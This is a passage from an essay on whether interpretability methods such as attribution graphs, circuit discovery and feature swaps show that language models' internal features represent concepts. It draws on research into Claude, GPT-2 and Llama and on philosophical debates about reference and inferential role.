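In another experiment, the researchers separated the part of a representation that the lens captures from the rest. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, they averaged Claude's activity over prompts that implied the same intermediate in different ways. The part of this average that the lens could express typically accounted for 10% to 15% of its variation. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

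Most of the activity that tracks an intermediate concept therefore has little to do with the inference, so a method that looks for activity correlated with the concept could easily select the wrong part. These results come from Anthropic's own models, and there is little outside confirmation so far. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### When the feature recurs and the role does not

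The same study separates activity from role most clearly. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked about the passage's language, Claude said it was French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text.

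"Spanish" was visible in the lens at similar rates in all these tasks, but it affected the answers to questions about the language and had almost no effect on the writing. This pattern held across eight passages. Someone who measured only activity would have wrongly concluded that all the tasks relied on the same representation.

The state's lack of effect on the continuation need not count against the view that it is a concept of Spanish. A fluent speaker doesn't reason from "this is Spanish" to each next word, and may continue a sentence by habit. The state affects what one would infer from the language, such as an author or a currency, while other states produce the routine continuation. On that view, the lack of effect is part of the evidence that the state's role is inferential. But it also means that no single state has the whole role we would expect knowledge of a language to have.

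Queloz and Beckmann argue that it is normal for a language model to have several partly overlapping forms of what we would treat as one concept, and for one part of the model to serve several tasks.

Claude can describe a different method of addition from the one it used. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95 from 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, but in the graph for the answer, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and the two combine to give 95. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in text and learns to add by a separate process. The addition features recur in tables and citations, but they apparently play no part in Claude's account of why the answer follows.

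A feature can also have different roles in different languages. Sun, Huang and colleagues report in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can answer a multi-hop question in English and fail on the same question in another language. A Texas feature might be active in both cases but support the answer "Austin" only in English, in which case its role would differ between the two languages. To test this, one would have to change the feature in both languages and compare the effects on the score of "Austin".

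## Whether the circuit found is the only one

An attribution graph gives one account of how a model reached an answer. If another search could produce an equally good account with no Texas step, the graph would be poor evidence that the Texas features have an inferential role. There may be several accounts because of redundancy, where the model has several routes to the answer. Claude, for example, uses both the Texas features and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The accounts of these routes can all be true. Underdetermination is more troubling, because the accounts contradict each other and we can't tell from the measurements which is right.

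Underdetermination certainly occurs in very small networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation for networks trained on simple logical functions. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms fitted the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. The 2026 paper reports signs of underdetermination in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but leaves open whether it also affects circuits made of features.

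### A search that avoids its earlier results

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their main task uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". They treated GPT-2 as a network of about 32,500 connections between its attention heads and MLP layers. They counted a small set of connections as a circuit if the model still produced the right name with all the other connections set to zero.

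The search gives each connection e an adjustable number l_e, which a function σ turns into a value between 0 and 1. The higher the value, the more the search favours keeping the connection. It then minimises

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first three terms favour circuits that give the right answer, are small, and leave the model unable to do the task if removed. The λs set the weight of each term. Chen and colleagues added the last term, which penalises reuse:

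L_overlap = (1/|E|) × sum of σ(l_e) over the connections in circuits already found

Here |E| is the total number of connections. The search can still reuse a connection, but only at a cost.

Two circuits found in this way, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, two circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%. Twenty searches on the names task found circuits that were right 99.6% of the time on average. Of the 7,382 connections in at least one of these circuits, only 11 were in all of them.

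Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to perform a task, not the mechanism behind it. Their results also allow a less radical reading, that the circuits have a small core in common and differ in the connections added to it. The 11 shared connections gave the right name more than 90% of the time on their own, and twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have shared none.

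The researchers reduced this core to three connections, which on their own gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers barred the search from using all three, it found good circuits for each of the two orders in which the names can appear but none for the whole task, so the task as a whole seems to need the core.

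The two large circuits are also probably not independent routes. If they were, GPT-2 should still be able to use one after losing the other. But when the researchers removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. In the latter case, the search shows what parts of GPT-2 can do in isolation, but not which parts the model relies on in normal operation.

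Some of the variety comes from the search methods. One established method returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it examined attention heads, and another did so when they changed only the names in the prompts. The variety also depends on what the circuits have to reproduce. With the Edge Pruning method, the least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4% when they only had to pick the right name, but by 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. This is encouraging for the argument from inferential role, because a role includes many effects, and requiring a circuit to account for more of them leaves fewer candidates.

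*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* supports the same conclusion. It tested every subset of a given group of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. It also found that two standard ways of removing neurons, setting them to zero and giving them activity from other prompts, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Whether a circuit is unique can therefore depend on the removal method.

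A second circuit is a problem for the argument only if it has a different intermediate step. Chen and colleagues' circuits are lists of connections without labels for what the connections carry. Two of these circuits could both pass through a state for "the person named only once", and they would then implement the same role in different ways.

### Why different circuits can have the same effect

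Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If a circuit's effect on the output is roughly the sum of its connections' contributions, different sets of connections can have the same total. For example, if four connections contribute 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the first and last add up to 1.3, and so do the middle two. Each pair is a circuit with the same effect, though the two share no connections.

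Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Removing a connection removes only its own contribution. The theorem ignores normalisation.
- On the prompts in question, the contributions to the answer scores approximately add up.
- The model's top answer leads every other by at least γ, and reducing the model to one of the circuits changes no score by more than δ, where δ is less than γ/2.
- Two sets of connections with little overlap have total contributions that differ by at most δ.

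Both circuits therefore give the same answers as the full model. The top answer loses less than γ/2 and every other answer gains less than γ/2, so the top answer stays the same.

Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions, since a circuit that changes the scores so little is faithful by definition. The more interesting question is whether a matching pair exists, and Chen and colleagues address it by counting. They consider all circuits with s of the model's E connections and divide the range of possible totals into cells of width δ. The number of cells is at most

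K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where B is the largest contribution a connection can make and D is the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two must share a cell. If there are enough more, two circuits in the same cell will also have little overlap.

The proof counts one connection for each attention head and MLP layer, which makes 156 in GPT-2, so there are fewer than 2^156 possible circuits. Since K is at least 2^D, the argument guarantees nothing once D reaches 156, which takes only two scores on each of 78 prompts. The experiments divide the model much more finely, so more circuits could share a cell by coincidence. But two circuits that share a cell agree with each other and may not agree with the model, and each further prompt or effect they must get right makes agreement harder.

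### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be necessary for a task and still reveal little about it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) propose that a circuit should also be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that it matters more for this task than for others.

They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the example's circuit C consisted of the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit S consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The two measures are

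consistency = average of |S ∩ C| / |C| over the examples

specificity gap = drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed − average drop when another task's circuit is removed

If an example's circuit has 100 neurons and four of them belong to the task's circuit, that example's consistency is 4%. The table shows results for two methods of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP, with consistency given as a median.

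| Units | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Because the circuits shared so much, removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Circuits made of neurons had almost no overlap between tasks, apart from two closely related sets of science questions, but they also varied greatly between examples of the same task. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of features were about as task-specific as circuits made of neurons and only slightly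 more consistent between examples.

The low consistency is less damaging to the argument than it looks, because a model that used concepts could also have a low score. In questions about state capitals, we would expect "say a capital" features in every example but Texas features only in those about Texas. The argument depends on the same features recurring whenever the same concept is involved. We could measure this by grouping questions by concept, such as a thousand questions about the capital, governor and climate of Texas.

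More seriously, the choice of method can affect the circuit more than the choice of task does. The component circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap score of only 0.23, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical circuits. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks scored 0.56. A role found in one method's circuit may therefore be missing from the other's.

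### Several mechanisms under one task

Chen and colleagues found different circuits for the same examples. It is also possible that a model handles different examples of a task differently, and that a search merges the mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created such a case on purpose. They mixed sums with questions about which object is in which box, and ran a standard search on Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each circuit by

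faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the lead of the right answer over a wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with the circuit's parts disabled as well. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
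| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for sums and the circuit for boxes each failed on the other's questions, but the mixed circuit did well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% also appeared in the sums circuit but not the boxes circuit, and 55% appeared in the boxes circuit but not the sums circuit. A high faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

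Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks without changing what the model had to do. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. Changing only the position of the item asked about could make a large difference. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

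Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the examples by which connections matter most for each, then searches for a circuit within each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by trying one group's circuit on another group. An attribution graph for a single prompt avoids the averaging problem, but only comparing many graphs can show that a feature has the same role across prompts. If the Texas features mattered only when "Dallas" came near the end of the question, a single graph couldn't reveal that.

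### Recognising a concept and writing the next word

The circuit a researcher finds also depends on what it is meant to explain. Attribution graphs normally explain the next word, but a model may represent something it doesn't go on to mention. If a prompt quotes an abusive message from a harassment report, the model may represent the message as abusive but write only that the platform "removed" it.

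Concept-targeted attribution, which Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) introduce in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, builds the same kind of graph for a different target. The target is the score of a probe trained to detect a concept in the model's activity x:

S = θ · x

where θ is the direction that the probe has learned to associate with the concept. The researchers built both kinds of graph for the same prompts in Gemma 2 2B, removed various features and measured the effects.

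| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the concept graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next-word graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms encode a concept and produce the text. The method itself produces some of this separation, because the concept-only features, which are missing from the next-word graph, tend to have little influence on the next word. More surprisingly, removing them lowered the toxicity score by more than half. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, and removing the concept-only features from Llama 3.2 1B had almost no effect on its truthfulness score.

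Features that make toxicity detectable without affecting the next word fail the test for mediation, at least for that word. They may still matter later in the text, or the probe may be detecting information that the model never uses, as happened at the line break in some of the poetry experiments. A graph that explains only the probe's score shows what causes a state but not what the state affects. Features that appear in both graphs are better candidates for an inferential role, because they connect recognising the concept with the response.

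### Features from different training runs

Attention heads and neurons are parts of the model, but features come from a tool that researchers train separately. Training starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed, so a run with a different seed could produce different features and graphs. Most research on this problem concerns sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders.

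In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose retrained an autoencoder with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features recurred. They recommend treating a set of features as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

More recent figures vary widely. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder used 64 at a time, 56% when it used 128, and almost none when it used 256. In the first two settings, stability generally increased with more training. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features were stable with a score of 0.869 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so researchers could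 check a feature without retraining the autoencoder.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict the next word, while the unstable ones had little effect individually, and most of them responded to rare surface forms in the text. This is some reason to expect that Texas features strong enough to change Claude's answer would recur. The study didn't test Anthropic's transcoder, but the Texas step also appeared in individual neurons in Llama.

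Features that differ between training runs can still span the same subspace. Suppose a model represents Texas in two coordinates and the activity on some prompt is (3, 1). One run might learn the two coordinates as its features, with activations of 3 and 1. Another might learn the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with activations of about 2.8 and 1.4. Both sets of features reproduce the activity exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs on an artificial model recovered the same subspace but divided it differently. An analyst could then establish the role of the subspace, but the role of each feature in it would depend on the seed. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, has a similar effect.

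Another check is to run the same tools on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so whatever a tool finds in it can't be a learned concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for how interpretable features are don't distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines more generally whether the tools do better than random baselines. Random networks may score as well as trained ones because text is already full of patterns, and even a random network passes some of them on. A feature that responds only to the word "Texas" could arise in this way.

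A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a learned concept. The swaps in the Dallas experiments are much stronger evidence, because a random network hasn't learned state capitals and wouldn't output "Sacramento" if researchers inserted its activity for California.

### Families of features

Queloz and Beckmann accept that models have many overlapping features and circuits, but argue that this doesn't count against understanding. They call language models polyphonic, meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel and add their results to a shared state. On this view, a group of features can together represent one concept, as the features labelled "Texas" do in the Dallas graph.

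They identify two mistakes in reasoning about such systems. In the localisation fallacy, researchers find a good circuit for some cases, see that it is inactive in others, and conclude that the model doesn't understand those, but another circuit may handle them. In the heuristic exclusion fallacy, researchers find that an answer depends partly on a crude heuristic and conclude that it can't reflect understanding. But when Claude adds 36 and 59, it gets the answer by combining two paths that are each too crude to give it alone. Similarly, the shortcut from Dallas to Austin doesn't show that the route through Texas is unimportant.

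Both points are sound, but some of the evidence for polyphony is weaker than Queloz and Beckmann suggest. They cite Chen and colleagues for the claim that several circuits can each perform a task, so the others can take over when one is suppressed. In GPT-2, however, removing one of the two large circuits reduced accuracy to chance. They have a better example in the same model's backup heads, which compensate when researchers suppress a head that copies the right name.

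Queloz and Beckmann tie understanding to what they call sound circuitry. Its states must correspond to the parts of the subject that matter for the task, on an interpretation with independent support, and its steps must use this correspondence. The circuitry must also be active, correctly applied and in control of the output. These requirements guard against the worry that their account can explain away any result. If a feature is inactive, another member of the family may have replaced it, and if the answer is wrong, a worse mechanism may have overridden a good one.

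The account is testable because it requires sound circuitry to be in control. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that Eshuijs and colleagues trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did well, but it relied on actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews, and replacing a name often reversed its classification. Sound circuitry for judging reviews therefore wasn't in control, whatever else the model contained. The claim that such circuitry is merely present is much harder to refute, since no search can examine every combination of parts. It may also be too easy to confirm, because a search such as Chen and colleagues' can find sufficient circuits almost on demand.

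The reply creates a problem for the argument from role to concept, because the argument's premises are about a single feature and would now have to be about a family of features. Suppose that a model represents Texas with one internal state for questions about capitals, another for governors and a third for climate, and that none of them works outside its own kind of question. Together they have much of the role of the concept, but they don't meet Evans's generality constraint. Queloz and Beckmann can still say that the model understands each kind of question, since their definition doesn't require the same circuitry in every case, but that doesn't show that the model has a single concept of Texas.

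A family of features could meet the constraint if its members were interchangeable. To test this, researchers would first choose the members using texts unrelated to the test questions. Then, while the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Oakland, they would replace the activity for California with the family's activity from a question about the Texan climate. If the model answered "Austin", and random groups of features of the same size had no such effect, the activity the model used for an inference about climate would also have worked for one about capitals.

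The closest existing evidence is the Jacobian lens experiment in which the same swap worked for many kinds of question but often failed. Polyphony could explain some of the failures, because other members of a family may have kept supporting the original answer. If so, the success rate should rise once researchers identify those members and change them too.

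## Whether a role fixes a meaning

The argument from inferential role needs the premise that a state with the role of a concept also has that concept's content. Without this premise, researchers could know what activates each of Claude's features on any prompt and what each feature then affects, and could have ruled out every rival circuit, but they would still not have shown that the Texas feature represents Texas. The premise is false if two different contents can share a role, and philosophers argued that they can long before circuit tracing existed.

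### Exchanging Texas and California

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued that we would know almost nothing about the physical world if, as Bertrand Russell held, we knew only its structure, meaning how its parts relate to each other but not what they are. Given enough objects, one can always find relations among them that have the required structure, so if we know only that such relations exist, we know only how many objects there are.

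Hilary Putnam later extended this kind of reasoning to language. In *Models and Reality* (1980), he argued that even a complete theory doesn't determine what its words refer to. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he showed how to reinterpret "cat" as referring to cherries and "mat" as referring to trees without changing the truth value of "A cat is on a mat".

A small circuit has the same problem. In this example, which uses invented weights, F1 and F2 are features for states, F3 and F4 are features for cities, and K is a feature for "capital".

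| Edge | Weight | Usual reading | Exchanged reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 → F3 | 1 | Texas supports Austin | California supports Sacramento |
| F2 → F4 | 1 | California supports Sacramento | Texas supports Austin |
| F1 → F4 | −0.5 | Texas inhibits Sacramento | California inhibits Austin |
| F2 → F3 | −0.5 | California inhibits Austin | Texas inhibits Sacramento |
| K → F3 and K → F4 | 1 | "capital" supports both cities | "capital" supports both cities |

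The last two columns contain the same statements in a different order. In general, an exchange π of features is a symmetry of a circuit if

w(π(i) → π(j)) = w(i → j) for all features i and j

and a circuit with such a symmetry fits both readings equally well.

Logic gives an even simpler example. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) hold that a symbol such as AND means conjunction only if it interacts in the right way with TRUE and FALSE. Consider a unit whose output is high exactly when both its inputs are high. If "high" stands for true, the unit computes AND. If "high" stands for false, the same unit computes OR, because its output is false exactly when both inputs are false.

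In the geography example, the features' links to words rule out the exchanged reading. The word "Dallas" activates F1, and F3 makes the model write "Austin". If F1 stood for California and F3 for Sacramento, the model would make one mistake when it read "Dallas" and an opposite one when it wrote "Austin". Yetman and Williams's criteria exclude this reading because they require the model's use of a feature to explain its success, and two mistakes that happen to cancel explain that success poorly.

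But a text-only model takes in and produces only text, and one can also swap the places the words refer to. Suppose "Dallas" referred to Oakland, "Texas" to California and "Austin" to Sacramento, and vice versa. The sentences "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" would still be true, and the model's circuits would be unchanged.

### Irregular structures

The exchange works because the example leaves out almost everything about the two states. Texas borders four other US states and California borders three. If a model had a feature for each neighbour, the Texas and California features would have different numbers of links to neighbours, and exchanging them would no longer preserve every edge. A model's structure allows fewer exchanges as the model learns more about each state.

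But Newman's own objection doesn't depend on symmetry. We can assign Norway to the Texas feature, Neptune to the Austin feature, and a different object to each remaining feature. We can then define a relation R that holds from one object to another exactly when the first object's feature supports the second's. Norway bears R to Neptune, and R matches the network perfectly, however irregular the network is.

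In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) gives two replies to Newman. First, he argues that the match between a model and the world isn't trivial, because the relation between the model's vectors is already given as the angle between them. Second, he defines a world model as a graph of concepts whose relations people can interpret, such as distance in time or one thing being a kind of another.

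The angle between vectors settles the relation only within the model, whereas R is a relation in the world. Requiring interpretable relations excludes R, but we impose that restriction on the contents and can't read it off the circuit. David Lewis defended a restriction of this kind against Putnam in 1984, arguing that some properties and relations are more natural than others and that a correct interpretation favours them. If Lewis is right, the irregularity of real structures rules out most of the remaining alternative interpretations, but if he is wrong, no amount of irregularity is enough to fix a meaning.

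### Matching two models without a dictionary

How many exchanges a real structure allows is partly an empirical question. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes an early result about word vectors trained separately on different languages. Researchers needed no translated word pairs to find a rotation that turned one language's vectors into another's.

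Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar with whole texts. They used embedding models, which turn a text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each pair of models they trained a translator on a million short passages from each, with no passage in common. The translator had to meet three main conditions:

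- Its output had to look like the target model's usual vectors.
- Translating a vector there and back had to restore the original.
- Distances between texts had to stay roughly the same.

When the two models had different base networks, the translated vector was closest to the correct vector, out of 8,192, in 82% to 100% of cases. If the structures had many near-symmetries, a translator could have met the same conditions with a wrong match. The high accuracy is therefore good evidence that the overall structure of such models is too irregular to allow large exchanges.

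The method was much less reliable on medical records, where accuracy between different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. These records were unlike the training texts, and they may resemble each other so closely that more of them could be exchanged for one another. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to choose the best of several runs.

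Even a perfectly accurate translator would leave two gaps in the argument from role to meaning. First, the translator relies on distances between texts, and these could be just as irregular in a system that had learned only associations. Second, the translator matches texts with other texts, so the two models would align just as well if every word in the training data referred to something else.

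Matching text with images should bring us closer to the world. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to pair categories of images with their names using only the distances within each model. If X contains the distances between images and Y those between names, they look for the pairing π that minimises

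sum of l(X(i, j), Y(π(i), π(j))) over all i and j

where l measures how far two distances differ. They found non-trivial matches for many sets of categories but warn that an arbitrary set may not have one. An invented example shows why. Suppose that cats and dogs have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.1 to aeroplanes. The aeroplane is easy to identify, but exchanging cats and dogs leaves every similarity as it was.

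Agreement between image and text models also seems to be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both kinds of model. The average overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 image-caption pairs to choose from to 0.8% with 15 million. Overlap between models of the same kind stayed stable as the data grew. In a large collection, a car's nearest neighbours in an image model may be cars in the same pose, while in a language model they are captions about the same make of car. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that more capable language models align better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative, but still much less well than two models of the same kind align with each other.

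Shared structure might therefore be enough to distinguish a state from an animal, but it is much less likely to be enough to distinguish Texas from California, as the Dallas example requires.

### The same role with a different referent

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750, before modern chemistry, a speaker on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same beliefs about how this liquid looks, tastes and behaves. Putnam argued that "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O when the speaker on Earth used it and to XYZ when their double did.

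The Twin Earth example also applies to language models. Suppose Twin Earth has its own Texas, and its people have written exactly the same texts as we have. A company on each planet trains a model on these texts, using the same architecture and random seed. The two models end up with identical weights, so every attribution graph and intervention gives the same result in both. But each planet's texts are about its own Texas. If the two models' Texas features refer to different places, evidence from circuits cannot show it.

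Williams and colleagues list several things that might fix what an internal state represents: its relations to inputs, outputs, other internal states and the training examples. Circuit tracing provides evidence about all of these except the relation to the training examples, which is where the twin models differ.

Block divided meaning into two components partly in response to such cases. On his theory, the twin features have the same conceptual role but refer to different things. Circuit tracing would then be evidence only for conceptual role, the inner component. This weakens the argument's conclusion from "F has Texas as its content" to "F has the inner component of the concept of Texas", which an association lacks.

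Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that a theory that divides meaning into inferential role and reference has to explain why the two match. Otherwise a sentence could have the inferential role of "4 is a prime number" but be true if and only if water is wet. The objection is weaker if a state's role restricts what it can refer to, which is plausible. A state that supports conclusions about capitals, governors and borders is unlikely to refer to a liquid, even if its role doesn't determine which of two Texases it refers to.

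Harman's version of the theory avoids the problem by counting a concept's relations to the world as part of its role, so the twin features have different roles. This makes the premise that role fixes content safer, but it also makes the role harder to establish, because circuit tracing reveals only the part inside the model.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill respond to the reference problem by denying that reference determines meaning. They have in mind Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's (2020) argument about an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on a conversation between two people on land. The octopus can't pick out a coconut when it needs to, however skilfully it uses the word "coconut", so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meanings.

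In reply, Piantadosi and Hill point to words and phrases that have a meaning but no clear referent, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine". Even "postage stamp" doesn't seem to get its meaning from the stamps we have seen. A country could make its stamps out of glass, and intelligent ants could use a scent. These would all be stamps because one pays for them and attaches them to letters to have the letters delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people understood at once that they could buy stamps with a card.

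On this view, reference is one optional aspect of a word's role. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, much as people lacked part of the concept of water before they knew its chemical formula. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that one can find out what meanings a model has only by studying how its internal states relate to each other, not by studying its architecture or training data. This is one of the clearest philosophical reasons for tracing circuits.

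Their examples show that a word can have meaning without referring to anything, but not that a role is enough when a word does refer. The best-known examples in circuit tracing involve names of places and people. "Postage stamp" applies to whatever plays a certain part in sending letters, so its role largely determines what it applies to. Role alone doesn't determine what "Texas" refers to, because a place on Twin Earth could play every part that Texas plays in our texts without being Texas.

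Many philosophers prefer a historical account of how names refer. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke held that a name refers to whatever people first gave it to, and that later speakers inherit this reference from the people they learned the name from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this idea to language models. We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community whose use of his name goes back to him. A model trained on that community's texts may inherit the reference in a similar way. This account gives the right result for the twin models, since each inherits the reference of "Texas" from the people who wrote its training texts.

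Søgaard argues that understanding a language takes more than such a history. He imagines two models that have learned from the same texts to complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on a link between slamming and doors, and the other on a link between Benny and doors. Researchers could use attribution graphs to tell the two models apart. The models' words have the same history, but only the first model has learned something about slamming. A model could therefore refer to Texas by inheritance while its internal states linked the word only to whatever tends to accompany it.

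Søgaard holds that language models have both inferential semantics (relations between pieces of text) and referential semantics (relations between words and the world). He thinks structure inside the model may fix what colour words refer to, while what proper names refer to depends more on history. He also distinguishes strong reference, to the world itself, from weak reference, to some other representation of it, such as images or brain activity.

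His main argument for weak reference is that one can extract a bilingual dictionary from two models without any translated examples. He thinks this would be impossible if the models had learned only inferential relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result as evidence that words have similar conceptual roles in different languages. Their reading assumes less, because two similar networks of roles would align even if neither referred to anything.

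### Which links count

It is also unclear how much of a feature's role has to match a concept's role for the feature to have that concept's content. In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Lepore posed a dilemma for inferential role theorists. If every inference a person would make contributes to a concept, then two people who disagree about anything connected with Texas have different concepts of Texas, and a person's concept changes whenever they learn something new about it. If only some inferences contribute, theorists have to say which. The traditional answer was the inferences that hold by definition, but W. V. Quine had argued in 1951 that no one can draw a clear line between truths of meaning and truths of fact.

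The dilemma applies to comparisons between models. Researchers have labelled parts of both Claude and Llama "Texas", which suggests that the two models have the same concept, though they surely differ in some of what they have learned about Texas. If every link counts, Claude and Llama don't share the concept, and neither do two versions of Claude if one was trained on more recent news. If only the links on the path from Dallas to Austin count, Claude and Llama do share it, but only because the researchers chose those links.

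Fodor and Lepore also objected that inferential roles don't combine as meanings should. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) discusses their example of someone who infers "dangerous" from "brown cow". The inference is part of the role of "brown cow", but it doesn't come from the role of "brown" or of "cow". Fodor and Lepore conclude that it reflects a belief about brown cows and has nothing to do with meaning.

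Arai and Tsugawa reply that this presupposes the distinction Quine rejected. They add that language models learn "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" by the same process, and nothing in the training data marks either as a definition. This is a fair defense of a theory that isn't committed to roles combining perfectly. But it makes the problem of selection worse, because training gives researchers no basis for deciding which of a feature's links belong to its meaning.

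Block's proposal that meanings can be more or less similar fits language models better than a strict test of whether two meanings are the same. One could measure how much the effects of two models' Texas features overlap, and compare the result with the overlap between features for Texas and California. Lindsey and colleagues similarly measured overlap between the features active on translated paragraphs.

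Fodor and Lepore also anticipated this reply. To count the links that two roles share, we must already know that those links lead to the same concept in both systems. For example, we can say that the Texas features in two models both support "Austin" only if we can identify the Austin feature in each model, and that requires comparing the Austin features' roles.

Methods that match whole structures at once can avoid this problem because they don't need to start from a pair of concepts known to be the same. Jha and colleagues' translators do this, though they match texts rather than features. Language models also have fixed points of comparison that minds lack. Two models may use the same token for "Austin", so researchers can compare how each model's Texas feature affects that token without first deciding what either feature means.

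Which links to count can then depend on the question. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of how to divide a network into parts. They doubt that there is a single correct division, and suggest choosing one by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Applied to concepts, this would allow two models to share a concept of Texas for questions about US geography but not for questions about Texan law. Circuit tracing can support such limited claims, but not an unqualified claim that two models have the same concept.

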